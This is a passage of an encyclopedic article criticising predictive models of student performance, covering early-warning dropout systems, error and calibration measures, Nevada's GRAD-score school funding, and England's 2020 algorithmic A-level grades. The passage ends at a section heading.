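# Criticism of predictive AI for measuring student performance in education

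## How student prediction systems work and what they are for

Predictive AI refers to machine-learning models that estimate a person's future or unobserved outcome from other people's records. In education, the outcome is usually a failed course, a dropout or a grade. For more than a decade, schools, universities and governments have used these estimates to choose which students get extra help, to allocate money and, in England in 2020, to award exam grades. A few of the models are complex, but many are simple regressions. Both kinds face much the same criticism, most of which concerns particular steps in how the systems work.

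### From old records to a flag

A school district may want to know in October which of its ninth-graders will not graduate. To predict this, it can use its records of students who were in ninth grade five or six years earlier, because it knows which of them graduated. The model's inputs are those students' ninth-grade attendance, marks, suspensions and test scores. Its target outcome, the recorded event it has to predict, is whether each student graduated.

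*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) describes how training links the inputs to the outcome in a model that predicts students' grade averages. The software assigns weights to the inputs, compares each prediction with the student's actual average, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Linear regression is the classic method, and neural networks work in a fundamentally similar way. Staff then run the current ninth-graders' records through the trained model, which gives each student a risk score, an estimate of how likely the bad outcome is.

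A district can train a model only on data it has recorded. It may want to know which students need help, but it has no record of need, so it uses on-time graduation as a proxy. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something nobody measured directly.

In *Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics*, Sonkhanani, Chibaya and Nyirenda (2026) describe how a school could use student data to predict grades and help students at risk of failing. They started with 4,424 student records and 35 attributes, cut the attributes to 14, trained on 80% of the records and used the rest for tuning and testing. In their proposed system, teachers see a dashboard with each student's probability of failing, predicted final grade and the inputs that most influenced the prediction. In their example, a student with a first-semester average of 48%, irregular attendance and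 parents with little schooling has a predicted 0.82 probability of failing. This is above their suggested threshold of 0.70, so the system flags the student to staff, who can offer tutoring or a remedial class before the final exam.

People choose whether to set the threshold at 0.70 or 0.50, often taking into account how many students the staff can see. The meaning of a high or low score also varies between systems. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used over 40 inputs to estimate the probability that a student would graduate on time, so a low score meant a higher risk of not doing so.

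After a system flags a student, school staff carry out the intervention, which varies a great deal. The U.S. Department of Education surveyed 2,142 public high schools in 2014–15 and asked those with an early warning system how they responded to flags. Most called a meeting of teachers and administrators (85%) or a meeting with parents (83%). Fewer required tutoring (61%), and only 37% assigned an adult mentor. An administrator or a counsellor usually ran the system, and checking it once a week was most common. About half of the schools said that they only sometimes or rarely coordinated the system with their other forms of support.

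"Early warning system" is a broader term than "predictive AI". It covers any system that flags students as likely to fail or drop out so that staff can step in, and some use no trained model. *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, from the Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University, describes one in Pasco County, Florida, that alerts teachers and social workers when a student crosses set thresholds. A person wrote that rule, whereas machine-learning software derives its rule from data on past students, which can make the rule more accurate but also harder to inspect.

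### Measuring, forecasting and diagnosing

A risk score forecasts an event, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of how much a student has learned. An exam does measure learning, and the mark reflects, with some error, what the student can do that day. A student who understands algebra but has missed thirty days of school can have a high risk score, while one who attends every day and hands in his homework but cannot add fractions can have a low one.

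Some educational AI does try to measure what students can do. Tutoring software can estimate from a student's answers which problems she can now solve, and Gillani and colleagues report that proponents expect such estimates to make separate tests unnecessary. These estimates are based on the student's own work in the subject, so they are much more like an exam than a dropout score.

A forecast does not diagnose why a student struggles. *The High Cost of Dropouts*, by the software vendor Frontline Education, quotes an earlier guide that describes the predictors of dropping out as "symptoms of the dropout process that is in progress". *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* (Sparks, 2024) describes a large urban district where the researcher Yusuf Canbolat studied a system that logged missed classes but not the reasons for them, so a family holiday and a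 chronic illness produced the same entry. A consortium of early-warning research groups now advises schools to pair every alert with an analysis of root causes. This is sensible advice, and it implies that an alert alone does not identify those causes.

Problems arise when an institution treats a forecast as something else. It may treat a predicted grade as an earned one, or assume that a high risk score means weak academics and assign a tutor to a student who needs help with transportation.

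### Four uses, and how common they are

The most common use is dropout warning, in which a school flags students whose attendance, behaviour and marks resemble those of earlier dropouts. Universities use similar software in advising. It scores each student, and an adviser contacts those past a threshold. Georgia State University is the usual example. Governments can use scores to allocate money, as Nevada has done to decide which students bring their schools extra funds. A model can also assign grades, as in England when the government cancelled the 2020 exams.

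*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, surveyed teachers and parents about schools' use of prediction. Of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 61% said that in 2024–25 their school used student data to predict such things as whether individual students would drop out or be ready for college. Among parents, 56% were concerned about the practice. *School Attendance Suffers as Parent Attitudes Shift* (Blad, 2024) reports that 70% of districts in a survey of 190 superintendents were using early warning systems to address absenteeism. In 2025–26, an attendance effort covering 146 districts flagged about 200,000 students as at risk of chronic absence, according to Education Week's *Student Absenteeism* (2026). These surveys do not separate trained models from simple rules like Pasco County's,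 so they show how common flagging is but give only an upper limit on how often it uses machine learning.

By 2021 an estimated 1,400 American institutions had invested in predictive analytics, according to *Big Data on Campus* by Kelli Bird and three co-authors in Education Next. Yet only 22% of respondents to a survey by EDUCAUSE (2024), the association for technology in higher education, said that their institution used AI tools for student success analytics. Part of the gap is probably vocabulary, since college staff may not think of a regression-based risk score as AI. Another part is that staff don't always use the systems their colleges buy. The consultancy Tyton Partners (2025) found that just 3% of frontline staff used the AI features in their advising technology, and those who didn't often distrusted the features or had no training. In Flaherty's *2025 Survey of College and University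 Student Success Administrators* (2025), 35% of 204 administrators rated their college as highly effective at using student data to make decisions, though this figure is rough because only 8% of those invited replied.

The products are also changing. The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble*, from July 2026, describes systems that message students directly, without an adviser having to log in and act first.

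### Counting the errors

A hypothetical school can illustrate the measures of error. Of its 1,000 students, 100 will fail, so the base rate, or share who fail, is 10%. The model flags 100 students, and 60 of them fail.

| | Fail | Succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed students) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a flagged student who would have succeeded. The 40 false alarms make up 40% of the 100 flags, but the false-alarm rate is 4.4%, because it is the share of the 900 successful students who were flagged. A vendor might quote the smaller figure and a critic the larger one, but both are correct and describe the same 40 students. The model also missed 40 of the 100 students it was meant to find.

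Accuracy, the figure most often advertised, is the share of all students whom the model classifies correctly. Here that is 60 plus 860 out of 1,000, or 92%. When failure is rare, accuracy can be high even if the model identifies none of the students who will fail. In this example, a school that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, because it would be right about all 900 students who succeed.

The same thing happens with real data. Bird and her co-authors predicted which community college students in Virginia would earn a credential within six years, and a simple regression was right 82% of the time. Only 34% earned one, so predicting that nobody would is right 66% of the time. Sonkhanani and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy on their test records. If "positive" means a pass, the published figures imply 443 students, of whom 87 failed, and the model missed 18 of those failures. Predicting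 that everyone would pass would have been 80% accurate.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the invented school flags 200 students and catches 80 of the 100 who will fail, it misses only 20, but 120 of its flags (60%) are false alarms. Its accuracy drops to 86%, which is lower than if it flagged nobody. A counsellor might still prefer this threshold. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the c-statistic, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen graduate as more likely to graduate than a randomly chosen non-graduate. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0, and many researchers treat 0.8 as good. When the prediction is a grade, they tend to report R², the share of the variation in grades that the model accounts for. Sonkhanani and colleagues reached an R² of 0.70.

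A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the students given a 30% risk have the bad outcome. Suppose the invented model gave each flagged student a risk of 60% and everyone else 4.4%. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 flagged students fail and so do 40 of the other 900, but it would still make every error in the table. A score can also be calibrated for a school as a whole but not for groups within it. If half of the flagged students live east of the river and half live west, and 35 of the eastern students fail but only 25 of the western students do, then the 60% score is too low for the eastern group, whose failure rate is 70%, and too high for the western group, whose rate is 50%.

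### The case for prediction

Defenders of these systems begin with the shortage of staff. An adviser at a large public university may have 400 students or more, The EDU Ledger reports, and Sonkhanani and colleagues describe schools in Malawi with as many as 75 students to a teacher. Nobody can monitor that many, so some students will go without attention whatever the school does. If the counsellor at the invented school has time for 100 students and picks them at random, about 10 of them will be students who are going to fail. If she picks from the flagged students, 60 will be. The other 40 meetings will be unnecessary, but a defender can fairly say that each takes up half an hour of a student's time.

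Early warning systems assume that dropping out is a gradual process which educators can spot well before it ends, as Clausen et al. put it in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*. Colleges usually wait for a failed course before they act. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) argues for moving support forward to the end of the first term, based on an estimated effect of about 25 percentage points. But the same paper counts 66% of its entering students as poorly matched to the pace of the curriculum. Flagging two-thirds of a class does little to narrow down who needs support, so changing the curriculum may be the better remedy. The argument for acting early also doesn't specifically favour prediction systems, because a simple attendance rule can prompt early action too.

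Without a prediction system, schools in practice rely on teachers' hunches or nothing. Teachers are more likely to notice a student who makes trouble than one who quietly stops trying. Marcia Davis of Johns Hopkins University, who has evaluated several early warning systems, told Sparks that staff often already know the students with many warning signs, and that the data are useful for finding the "quietly struggling" ones, provided that coaches help teachers to use them. Hunches also leave no record. The table of errors above is possible only because a model's predictions are recorded in advance, and nobody draws up such a table for teachers' hunches. *How to Tackle Chronic Absenteeism*, from the American Institutes for Research, cites the institute's own evaluation of one early warning process, which it found promising for reducing chronic absence and course failure.

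The case for these systems is serious, but it assumes that the score identifies the students who need help, that the help does some good, and that a wrong flag does little harm. Critics dispute all three assumptions. They say that predicted risk is a poor measure of a student's need, which matters most when funding depends on the score. They also object to judging a student by other students' results, as England did with its exam grades. They say that the forecasts are less accurate for individuals than the headline figures suggest, that the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and that neither including race and income as inputs nor leaving them out fixes this. They argue that even a correct forecast may prevent nothing, and their main example is Wisconsin's decade of dropout warnings. The label itself may harm the student, and often neither she nor her parents can see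 the score, learn how the model produced it, or appeal.

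## Whether a predicted risk measures a student's need

Construct validity is whether a number measures what people use it to measure. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. A test can give consistent results, and even predict real outcomes, without measuring what its users think it measures. A mathematics test full of long word problems may predict later marks quite well, but for a child who has just begun to learn English, it largely measures reading.

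Need is as hard to observe as anxiety. Critics therefore argue, in four steps, that a risk score is a poor guide to who should get help:

1. The model predicts a recorded event, such as graduating on time.
2. That event is only a proxy for what the school cares about, which may be how much a student has learned or how much help she needs.
3. The school or government treats the score as a measure of learning or need, and hands out help accordingly.
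4. So even an accurate prediction can send help to the wrong students.

This argument would hold even if the model never made a mistake. More data and better software could improve its predictions of graduation without making the score a better measure of need, so citing the model's accuracy does not answer the argument. Defenders would do better to reply that risk and need nearly always go together, or that graduation is itself the purpose of the help.

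Some students are difficult cases for those replies. A boy with good attendance and generous teachers might graduate on time barely able to read a newspaper. A model that rated him safe would be right about his graduation, but a school that used the score to assign reading tutors would not have given him one. A girl whose family depends on public benefits might have near-perfect attendance because her grandmother drives her to school, and she would also score as safe. It is less clear that the school has misjudged her, since she may be learning well. But the score reflects how similar students fared with the support they already had, and she would lose her ride if her grandmother fell ill.

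People use "need" in more than one sense. Some mean a high chance of a bad outcome, which a risk score is meant to estimate. Others mean hardship that a fair school system should make up for, whether or not the student is likely to fail. A forecast cannot show whether the neediest students gain the most from help.

### Judgements inside the records

The model's inputs have a similar weakness. A mark is a teacher's judgement of a student's work, and a suspension reflects an adult's decision as well as a student's behaviour. Suppose two boys swear at their teachers, but only one teacher sends the boy to the office. Only that boy has a discipline record, so a model that uses such records may rate him as riskier. Attendance data, which look more objective, can also be incomplete. The district that Yusuf Canbolat studied logged absences without their causes.

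None of this need matter if the score is used only as a forecast. An unfair suspension still makes a student miss days of class and may make him more likely to drop out, in which case a higher predicted risk is correct. It matters much more if the school treats the score as a measure of need, because differences between teachers then look like differences between students.

Staff judgement also affects the target outcome, since students cannot graduate unless teachers pass them. Generous marking at a school lowers students' predicted risk and also helps them graduate, so the model's predictions come true. Checking those predictions against graduation records would not reveal that the students had learned little.

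### How Nevada redefined "at-risk"

Nevada offers the best test of the argument because it ties school funding to the score. In 2019 its legislature replaced a 1967 school funding formula with the Pupil-Centered Funding Plan, which gives schools a base amount for each student and an additional sum for English learners, gifted students and "at-risk" students. The state at first defined "at-risk" by poverty. It counted more than 240,000 students as at-risk because they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunch, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*.

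Family income is also a proxy for need, and in Nevada lunch eligibility had become an imprecise one. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation WestEd, reports that 82% of the state's students were eligible in 2023–24. The Commission on School Funding (2024), the state body that reviews the funding formula, called the lunch measure "overly broad".

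A 2023 Nevada law, SB503, narrowed at-risk status to the fifth of students "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate" and left the choice of measure to the State Board of Education. Nevada uses the Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score from Infinite Campus, which supplies the state's student record system. The company's machine-learning software uses 70 to 75 facts about a student's marks, attendance, behaviour, home circumstances and economic stability to calculate a score from 50 to 150. A low score means a low predicted chance of graduating on time.

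Around October 1 each year, Nevada's education department finds the cutoff score for the lowest fifth of students, which was 72 when The Nevada Independent reported on it. The department counts the students at or below that score in each district, and the count sets the next year's funding. Districts receive an extra 0.35 of the base amount for each at-risk student. In fiscal year 2025 the base was $9,414, so the extra was $3,294.

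Nevada pays only the largest supplement for which a student qualifies, so not every student in the lowest fifth brings at-risk money. An English learner with a low GRAD score brings the English-learner money instead. Brown and Tonking (2026) report in *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* that 95,477 students met the at-risk definition for fiscal 2026. Only 50,970 of them brought at-risk money, at $3,301 each.

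The new definition cut the number of at-risk students from more than 240,000 to about 63,000, while funding for each rose from about $300 to almost $3,000. Based on those rounded figures, total funding grew from roughly $72 million to $189 million, so the increase per student came from both a larger total and a smaller number of students. If the state had spread the new total over the old 240,000 students, funding would have been about $790 each.

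### Which students the score selects

The State Board asked for a closer look at the indicator in December 2024. Tanner and colleagues used statewide student records for 2022–23 and 2023–24 to compare students the score flagged with those it did not, and to see which students stayed flagged from one year to the next.

The score flagged 46% of Black students as at-risk, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students, compared with 20% of all students. It flagged 24% of boys and 17% of girls. These gaps do not show that the score is wrong, because on-time graduation rates may differ as much between the groups, and the study does not report those rates. A flag brings money to the student's school, so it is not simply a penalty. Whether a model should use race as an input is also disputed.

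Most flagged students were poor. The study measured poverty by direct certification, which automatically gives a child free lunch if the family takes part in certain assistance programmes. It covered 74% of flagged students and 42% of all students. But most poor students were not flagged. The Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) reports that 36% of directly certified students had the at-risk flag. The girl with the helpful grandmother would be among the other 64%.

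Flagged students also did badly on state tests about seven months later. In English, 60% of them scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other students. In mathematics the figures were 70% and 32%. Tanner and colleagues took this as a sign that the indicator finds students who need academic support. The results are some evidence for that, but a good part of the agreement arises because the risk score uses academic performance as an input.

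In the same test results, the score flagged only 39% of students at the lowest level in English. The other 61% currently read poorly but were not flagged, like the boy who graduates without reading well. Many were missed because the state flagged one student in five, while about a third of tested students were at the lowest level. Even a score designed solely to find weak readers could have reached only about 60% of them. The rest were missed because of how the score ranks students. Some flagged students read adequately but have other problems, such as poor attendance.

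The study does not test whether the GRAD score predicts graduation. Its argument that the score targets money better than broad categories begins "Assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating". A test would count how many students who scored in the lowest fifth several years ago graduated on time, then repeat the count by race and by school. Without such a test, the finding that the indicator is "more targeted" means mainly that it covers fewer students, which random selection among poor students would also achieve.

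The assumption is especially doubtful for young children. Nevada's count includes children who have just started kindergarten, so the state relies on a forecast of whether they will graduate about thirteen years later. In October, a five-year-old has almost no grades or attendance record, so her GRAD score presumably depends mostly on her home and family finances. It may be closer to the old income measure than its supporters suggest.

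### Turnover from year to year

Serious disadvantage usually lasts for years, so a good measure of it should not pick out very different students each autumn. Tanner and colleagues compared the GRAD score with a hypothetical rule that would have counted every directly certified student as at-risk. The percentages are shares of each measure's 2022–23 count of at-risk students.

| | GRAD score | Direct certification |
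|---|---|---|
| Students counted, 2022–23 | 63,047 | 149,340 |
| Lost the status because their score or certification changed | 27% | 12% |
| Gained it for the same reason | 30% | 9% |
| Net change statewide by 2023–24 | −3.6% | −4.0% |
| Net change in Washoe County | −36% | −7% |

An appendix to the study assigns some of the direct-certification counts to different causes, which would change the 12% and 9% to 14% and 13%. With either set of figures, the GRAD score produced about twice as much turnover or more. This turnover barely shows in the net statewide change because about as many students gained the status as lost it.

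Some students also left the state's public schools or moved into another funding category. Of the 50,623 at-risk students who remained, about one in three (16,984) lost the status because of their score.

Some students may have lost the status because they really recovered. Others may have been close to the cut-off, where a small change in attendance is enough to move a student across it. And because the state always flags the lowest fifth, a student can lose the status without improving if enough other students get worse. The study does not separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the turnover is real change and how much is noise.

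Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost more than a third of its at-risk count in one year. Tiny Lincoln County gained 63%, although that was only 27 students. Whatever the cause, such changes are hard on school budgets, because schools spend this money on staff and programmes that they cannot easily set up and close down every year. Tanner and colleagues point out that part of the difference between the two measures is due to size, since funding tends to be less stable when a state selects a smaller group.

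### The case for the score and the case against

The best argument for the GRAD score is that money is limited and the old measure spread it thinly. Nevada schools received about $200 million for the state's 60,793 at-risk students in 2023–24, paid the following year, or $3,294 per student. Divided among the 143,433 students who would have qualified by direct certification, the same sum would have come to about $1,400 each. Tutoring and counselling are expensive, and a school can do much more with the larger amount.

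Defenders can also point to the wording of the law. Legislators asked for the students who most need help to graduate, not for a general measure of hardship, and Tanner and colleagues argue that an indicator tied to graduation will target that outcome better than a single demographic category. This is a fair reply to the second step of the critics' argument, because graduation is the law's stated goal and not a stand-in for it.

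Some students are likely to graduate only because they are already getting help, so a low predicted risk does not always mean that a student needs little support. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published in May 2026 by the education advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, includes a principal's account of a homeless student whom the school had worked hard to keep on track, and who did not qualify for at-risk money. If the score was accurate for that student, it was because of support that the school had to pay for some other way.

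The group also complains that the system punishes success, since a student who improves loses the funding that helped her improve. The incentive is real, but the group overstates its evidence when it assumes that the nearly 17,000 students who lost the status had begun to thrive. Some of them may not have improved, as the turnover figures show. The group prefers direct certification, which is steadier and easier to understand. The Commission on School Funding (2025) noted that most other states define at-risk status mainly by family poverty. But direct certification has its own problem of construct validity, because it would fund poor students who are doing well and pass over struggling students whose families receive no benefits.

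Educate Nevada Now's objection to labeling a fixed fifth of students at-risk is harder to answer. The state would label the same share even if every student became more likely to graduate, or if a recession hurt many families at once. In testimony to the Commission, the group described a promotional video in which Infinite Campus presented the score as something a customer could have "adjusted to meet the bandwidth", and concluded that the state had designed the formula to reduce eligibility (Educate Nevada Now, 2024). An adjustable threshold is normal for a risk score and does not prove that motive, but it does mean that the line between "at-risk" and "not at-risk" reflects how many students the state has decided to fund.

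### The secret weights

Infinite Campus treats the algorithm as proprietary, so nobody outside the company can say how much each of the 70 to 75 inputs counts towards the score. This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the score is valid, and education advocates have asked the state to disclose the weights. If attendance accounts for most of a student's score, the state is largely paying for absence. If family circumstances do, the state has brought back an income measure in a less visible form. In November 2025, members of the Commission discussed whether the algorithm uses gender, because it flagged boys at a higher rate.

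Secrecy also causes practical problems. Anna Colquitt, director of education policy at the Guinn Center, a Nevada research group that evaluated the new formula, said that because school leaders don't know the weights, they struggle to work out what help an at-risk student needs. Some principals told the Guinn Center's researchers that they did not know what the inputs were and might not be entering the right data. A student's score may then depend partly on how carefully the school office keeps its records, which has nothing to do with the student's need.

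The Commission has discussed a partial remedy, a stable index with fewer variables that would imitate the GRAD score and that anyone could check by hand. But an index that closely reproduces the GRAD score will select much the same students, so it would have the same weaknesses.

### The score in late 2026 and the 2027 legislature

Nevada was almost certainly still using the GRAD score to distribute money in December 2026. Under the state's usual timetable, funding for 2026–27 follows the October 2025 count, when that score was the measure in force. The fixed fifth was still in state law in May 2026. The State Board can choose another measure without a new law, and in October 2025 the Commission on School Funding heard that a Board subcommittee was reviewing direct certification, homelessness, foster care and test performance as possible replacements.

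Changing the fixed fifth is up to legislators, whose next regular session is in 2027. The Commission on School Funding may request one bill for that session. Its *Bill Draft Request* (2026), a set of slides from May, lists four possible topics. One is to remove the fifth from the law and let the State Board decide every two years how many students qualify, a change the Commission first voted for in March 2024. The Nevada Department of Education's *Support Materials* from July 2026 include a second version of the bill request and a separate document on the stability of at-risk funding.

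Another of the four topics is "stacking", which would let a student bring money for more than one category. In February 2026 the Commission backed stacking for categories other than special education, on condition that the state provides more money. Brown and Tonking estimated that full stacking, including special education, would add $146.9 million a year in at-risk funding. Without new money, the amount for each at-risk student would fall from $3,301 to $1,762.

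Instability has become the more urgent complaint. The statewide count of funded at-risk students fell from 60,793 to 50,970 in one year, and Educate Nevada Now says Clark County lost $36 million in at-risk money. The two-year average that Brown and Tonking modelled would soften such drops, raising the fiscal 2026 count by 9.6%. The Clark County School District supports a separate bill that would replace quarterly enrolment counts with one annual count (Focal News, *Nevada Bill Would Lock School Funding to October Enrollment*, 2026).

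Legislators could adopt all of these changes without learning whether the GRAD score identifies the students who need help. In April 2026 the at-risk working group of the Commission on School Funding was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

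## England's 2020 exam grades and being judged by other students' results

Nevada uses a forecast to distribute money, but in the summer of 2020 England used one to award qualifications. Students in England sit GCSE exams at about 16, and many go on to take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities choose students largely on these grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19 and told the exams regulator, Ofqual, that students should still receive grades.

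The government wanted each student to get the grade she would most likely have achieved, and the national spread of grades to be much like that of earlier years. Teachers therefore sent the exam boards an estimated grade for every student in every subject, and ranked the students who shared a grade. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains that people are better at comparing students with each other than at predicting exact grades.

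The teachers' estimates were high. If the boards had awarded them unchanged, the share of A-level entries graded A or A* would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Schools had also worked without a common standard, so some were probably strict and others generous. Ofqual's *Privacy impact statement* (2020) gives the resulting unfairness between students as a reason for adjusting the estimates, a process Ofqual called "standardisation".

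### From a school's past to a student's grade

Ofqual tested eleven versions of a model. Some predicted each student's marks from her own earlier exams. It chose a simpler approach, which worked out how many of each grade a school should get and let the teachers' ranking decide who got them. For an A-level subject, the steps were these:

1. The exam boards took the school's results in the subject for the previous three years and worked out what share of students had achieved each grade or better.
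2. They sorted students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE result, and counted how many in each band went on to each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band.
3. They used those national rates to estimate what the school's past students should have achieved and what the current class should achieve.
4. They moved the school's past results up or down by the difference between the two estimates.
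5. They ran down the teachers' ranking and gave out the grades in order until the shares matched.

Ofqual writes steps 1 to 4 as one formula:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ (qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

- k is a grade and j is a school, so the boards repeated the sum for every grade at every school.
- P is the predicted share of this year's class with grade k or better.
- c is the share of the school's past students who achieved grade k or better.
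- q is the share of this year's class who would get grade k or better if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSEs.
- p is the same estimate for the school's past students.
- r is the proportion of students whose earlier results the boards could find. They calculated it for the past students and for the current class, and used the lower figure. If r is 0, the school's past results stand unadjusted.

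In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students got a B or better, compared with the 38.3% predicted from their GCSEs using the national pattern. The current class had stronger GCSEs, which raised that prediction to 43.7%, and r was 0.89. The final prediction for the class was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. In a class of 35, the top 17 students would get a B or better.

The exam boards then spread each school's students along an artificial scale with 100 marks to a grade. They set the same cut-offs for all schools, chosen so that national results in each subject came out close to the prediction. Students just above or below a cut-off could change grade at this step.

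A student's own GCSE results counted only as part of the class average, and her teacher's estimated grade counted only in small classes. The model also made no allowance for schools that were improving. Ofqual considered projecting such trends forward but decided against it because few schools had them. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to distrust trends in general, but the decision put students at a disadvantage if their school really had improved.

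Suppose a chemistry class has 20 students. Over the past three years the school entered 60 students, three of whom failed, and the current class has similar GCSE results. The model predicts that 95% of the class, or 19 students, will pass, so the student ranked 20th gets a U, even if her teacher estimated a D and she knows enough chemistry to pass. If she had attended a school where nobody had failed in three years, the same ranking would have given her at least an E.

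The rounding was also harsher than it looks. Under Ofqual's formula, the lowest-ranked student in a class of 20 passes only if the predicted pass rate is at least 97.5%. If two of 60 past students failed, the rate is 96.7% and she would fail, even though that rate predicts only two-thirds of a failure in a class of 20. She could still have passed if the national cut-offs had moved far enough.

The strongest students had the opposite problem. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in three years, the best chemist in the class could get one only if her classmates' GCSE results were far enough above those of earlier students to raise the predicted share of A*s from zero to a minimum level. In a class of 20, that minimum was 2.5%.

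### The exception for small classes

A school that has entered six students for Latin in three years gives very little to predict from, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry:

H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n_current + 0.5/n_past)

This average stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. Where H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Where it was above 15, the model alone set the grades. In between, the boards blended the two, giving teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H) ÷ 10. A school with 8 students this year and 24 over the past three years has an H of 12, so its grade shares were weighted 30% to the teachers' grades and 70% to the model's. A school with no past entries kept its teachers' grades.

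Based on 2019 figures, about a fifth of A-level entries came from classes small enough to benefit. Since teachers' grades were generous on average, the exception for small classes raised results. Ofqual chose not to lower other students' grades to compensate, because that would have penalised students in large classes for generous grading in small ones.

### Why critics of predictive AI cite it

Ofqual's method was a statistical model, not machine learning. People chose the formula, the national rates came from counting, and no software adjusted weights to reduce the model's errors. Anyone with the data could reproduce a school's grades in a spreadsheet by following the published report.

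Critics of predictive AI cite the case because an institution acted on estimates made from other people's records, as it would with a dropout model. A neural network trained on the same records might have been more accurate, but a student could still have objected to being judged by other students' results. The case is also unusually easy to study, because Ofqual described its method in full and about 275,000 A-level students received their results on the same day.

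### What the model did to the grades

On 13 August 2020, A-level students learned their results. The final grade was lower than the teachers' grade in 39.1% of entries, or about 281,000, and higher in about 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but in 3.5% of entries, or about 25,000, the model lowered the grade by two or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' grade, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

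Results still rose compared with 2019, though not equally across types of school.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in A or A* (points) | Change in C or better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
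| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 | +5.0 |

Relative to their 2019 share, independent schools gained about 11%, comprehensives about 10% and colleges 1.5%. Independent schools and comprehensives therefore made similar proportional gains, although many people took the 4.7-point rise at independent schools as proof that the model favoured the rich. Class size probably explains much of the gap between colleges and independent schools, since colleges often teach large groups and independent schools small ones. Results by subject fit this explanation. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of students with an A or better was almost 20 points above the national prediction. In psychology, 8% of schools had entries that small, and the gap was half a point.

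So a rule with a sound statistical purpose let only some students benefit from their teachers' generous grading. Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would have an advantage. It did not intend to benefit private schools, but that made no difference to students at large colleges.

### How Ofqual tested the model

Nobody sat the 2020 exams, so Ofqual tested the model by using results from before 2019 to predict the 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the real grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real grade, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. At GCSE, which has more grades, 12 of 22 subjects reached that level.

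"Within one grade" is a lenient measure of accuracy. A student who earned a B counts as correctly predicted even if the model gave her an A or a C. Predicting a B for every A-level entry in 2019 would have been within one grade 68% of the time. Ofqual used a stricter measure to choose between models, the chance of getting the grade exactly right. It argued that the chosen model did about as well as ordinary marking, in which a different examiner might well have given the same script a different grade.

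The comparison has a serious flaw. The model needed a ranking of students, but Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it used the order of the students' actual exam marks, which are known only after an exam. The test therefore measures how well the model would work if every teacher ranked the class perfectly, an assumption Ofqual acknowledges. Real rankings contain errors, so the 2020 grades were less accurate than the test implies, by an amount nobody can calculate.

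Ofqual compared the gaps between groups of students in 2018, 2019 and 2020, after allowing for earlier attainment, and found no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias. The largest change it found was that boys' small advantage over similar girls, 0.11 of a grade in 2019, disappeared. Differences by family background changed by a few hundredths of a grade. This is useful evidence that the model did not widen the gaps much. But the model carried forward each school's past results, including any gaps in them, so similar gaps would be expected whether or not they were fair. Group averages also don't show whether an individual student's grade was fair.

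Critics had warned about this before results day. One message, released under freedom of information law and published as Schools Week's *email search results (FOI2021292)* (2021), cautioned that students would be judged on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". Ofqual also knew of the problem. Before the A-level results came out, its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* looked for outlying students, especially extremely able ones at schools with more average intakes. Ofqual later said the process "could not be relied upon" for these students.

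Only schools could appeal against grades. Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020), published a week before results day, explained that a school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide to its 2020 students' performance, for instance because it had recently become co-educational or had a student of unusually high ability. A student who thought her teachers had ranked her too low could only ask the school to check for mistakes.

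### Withdrawal, and the International Baccalaureate

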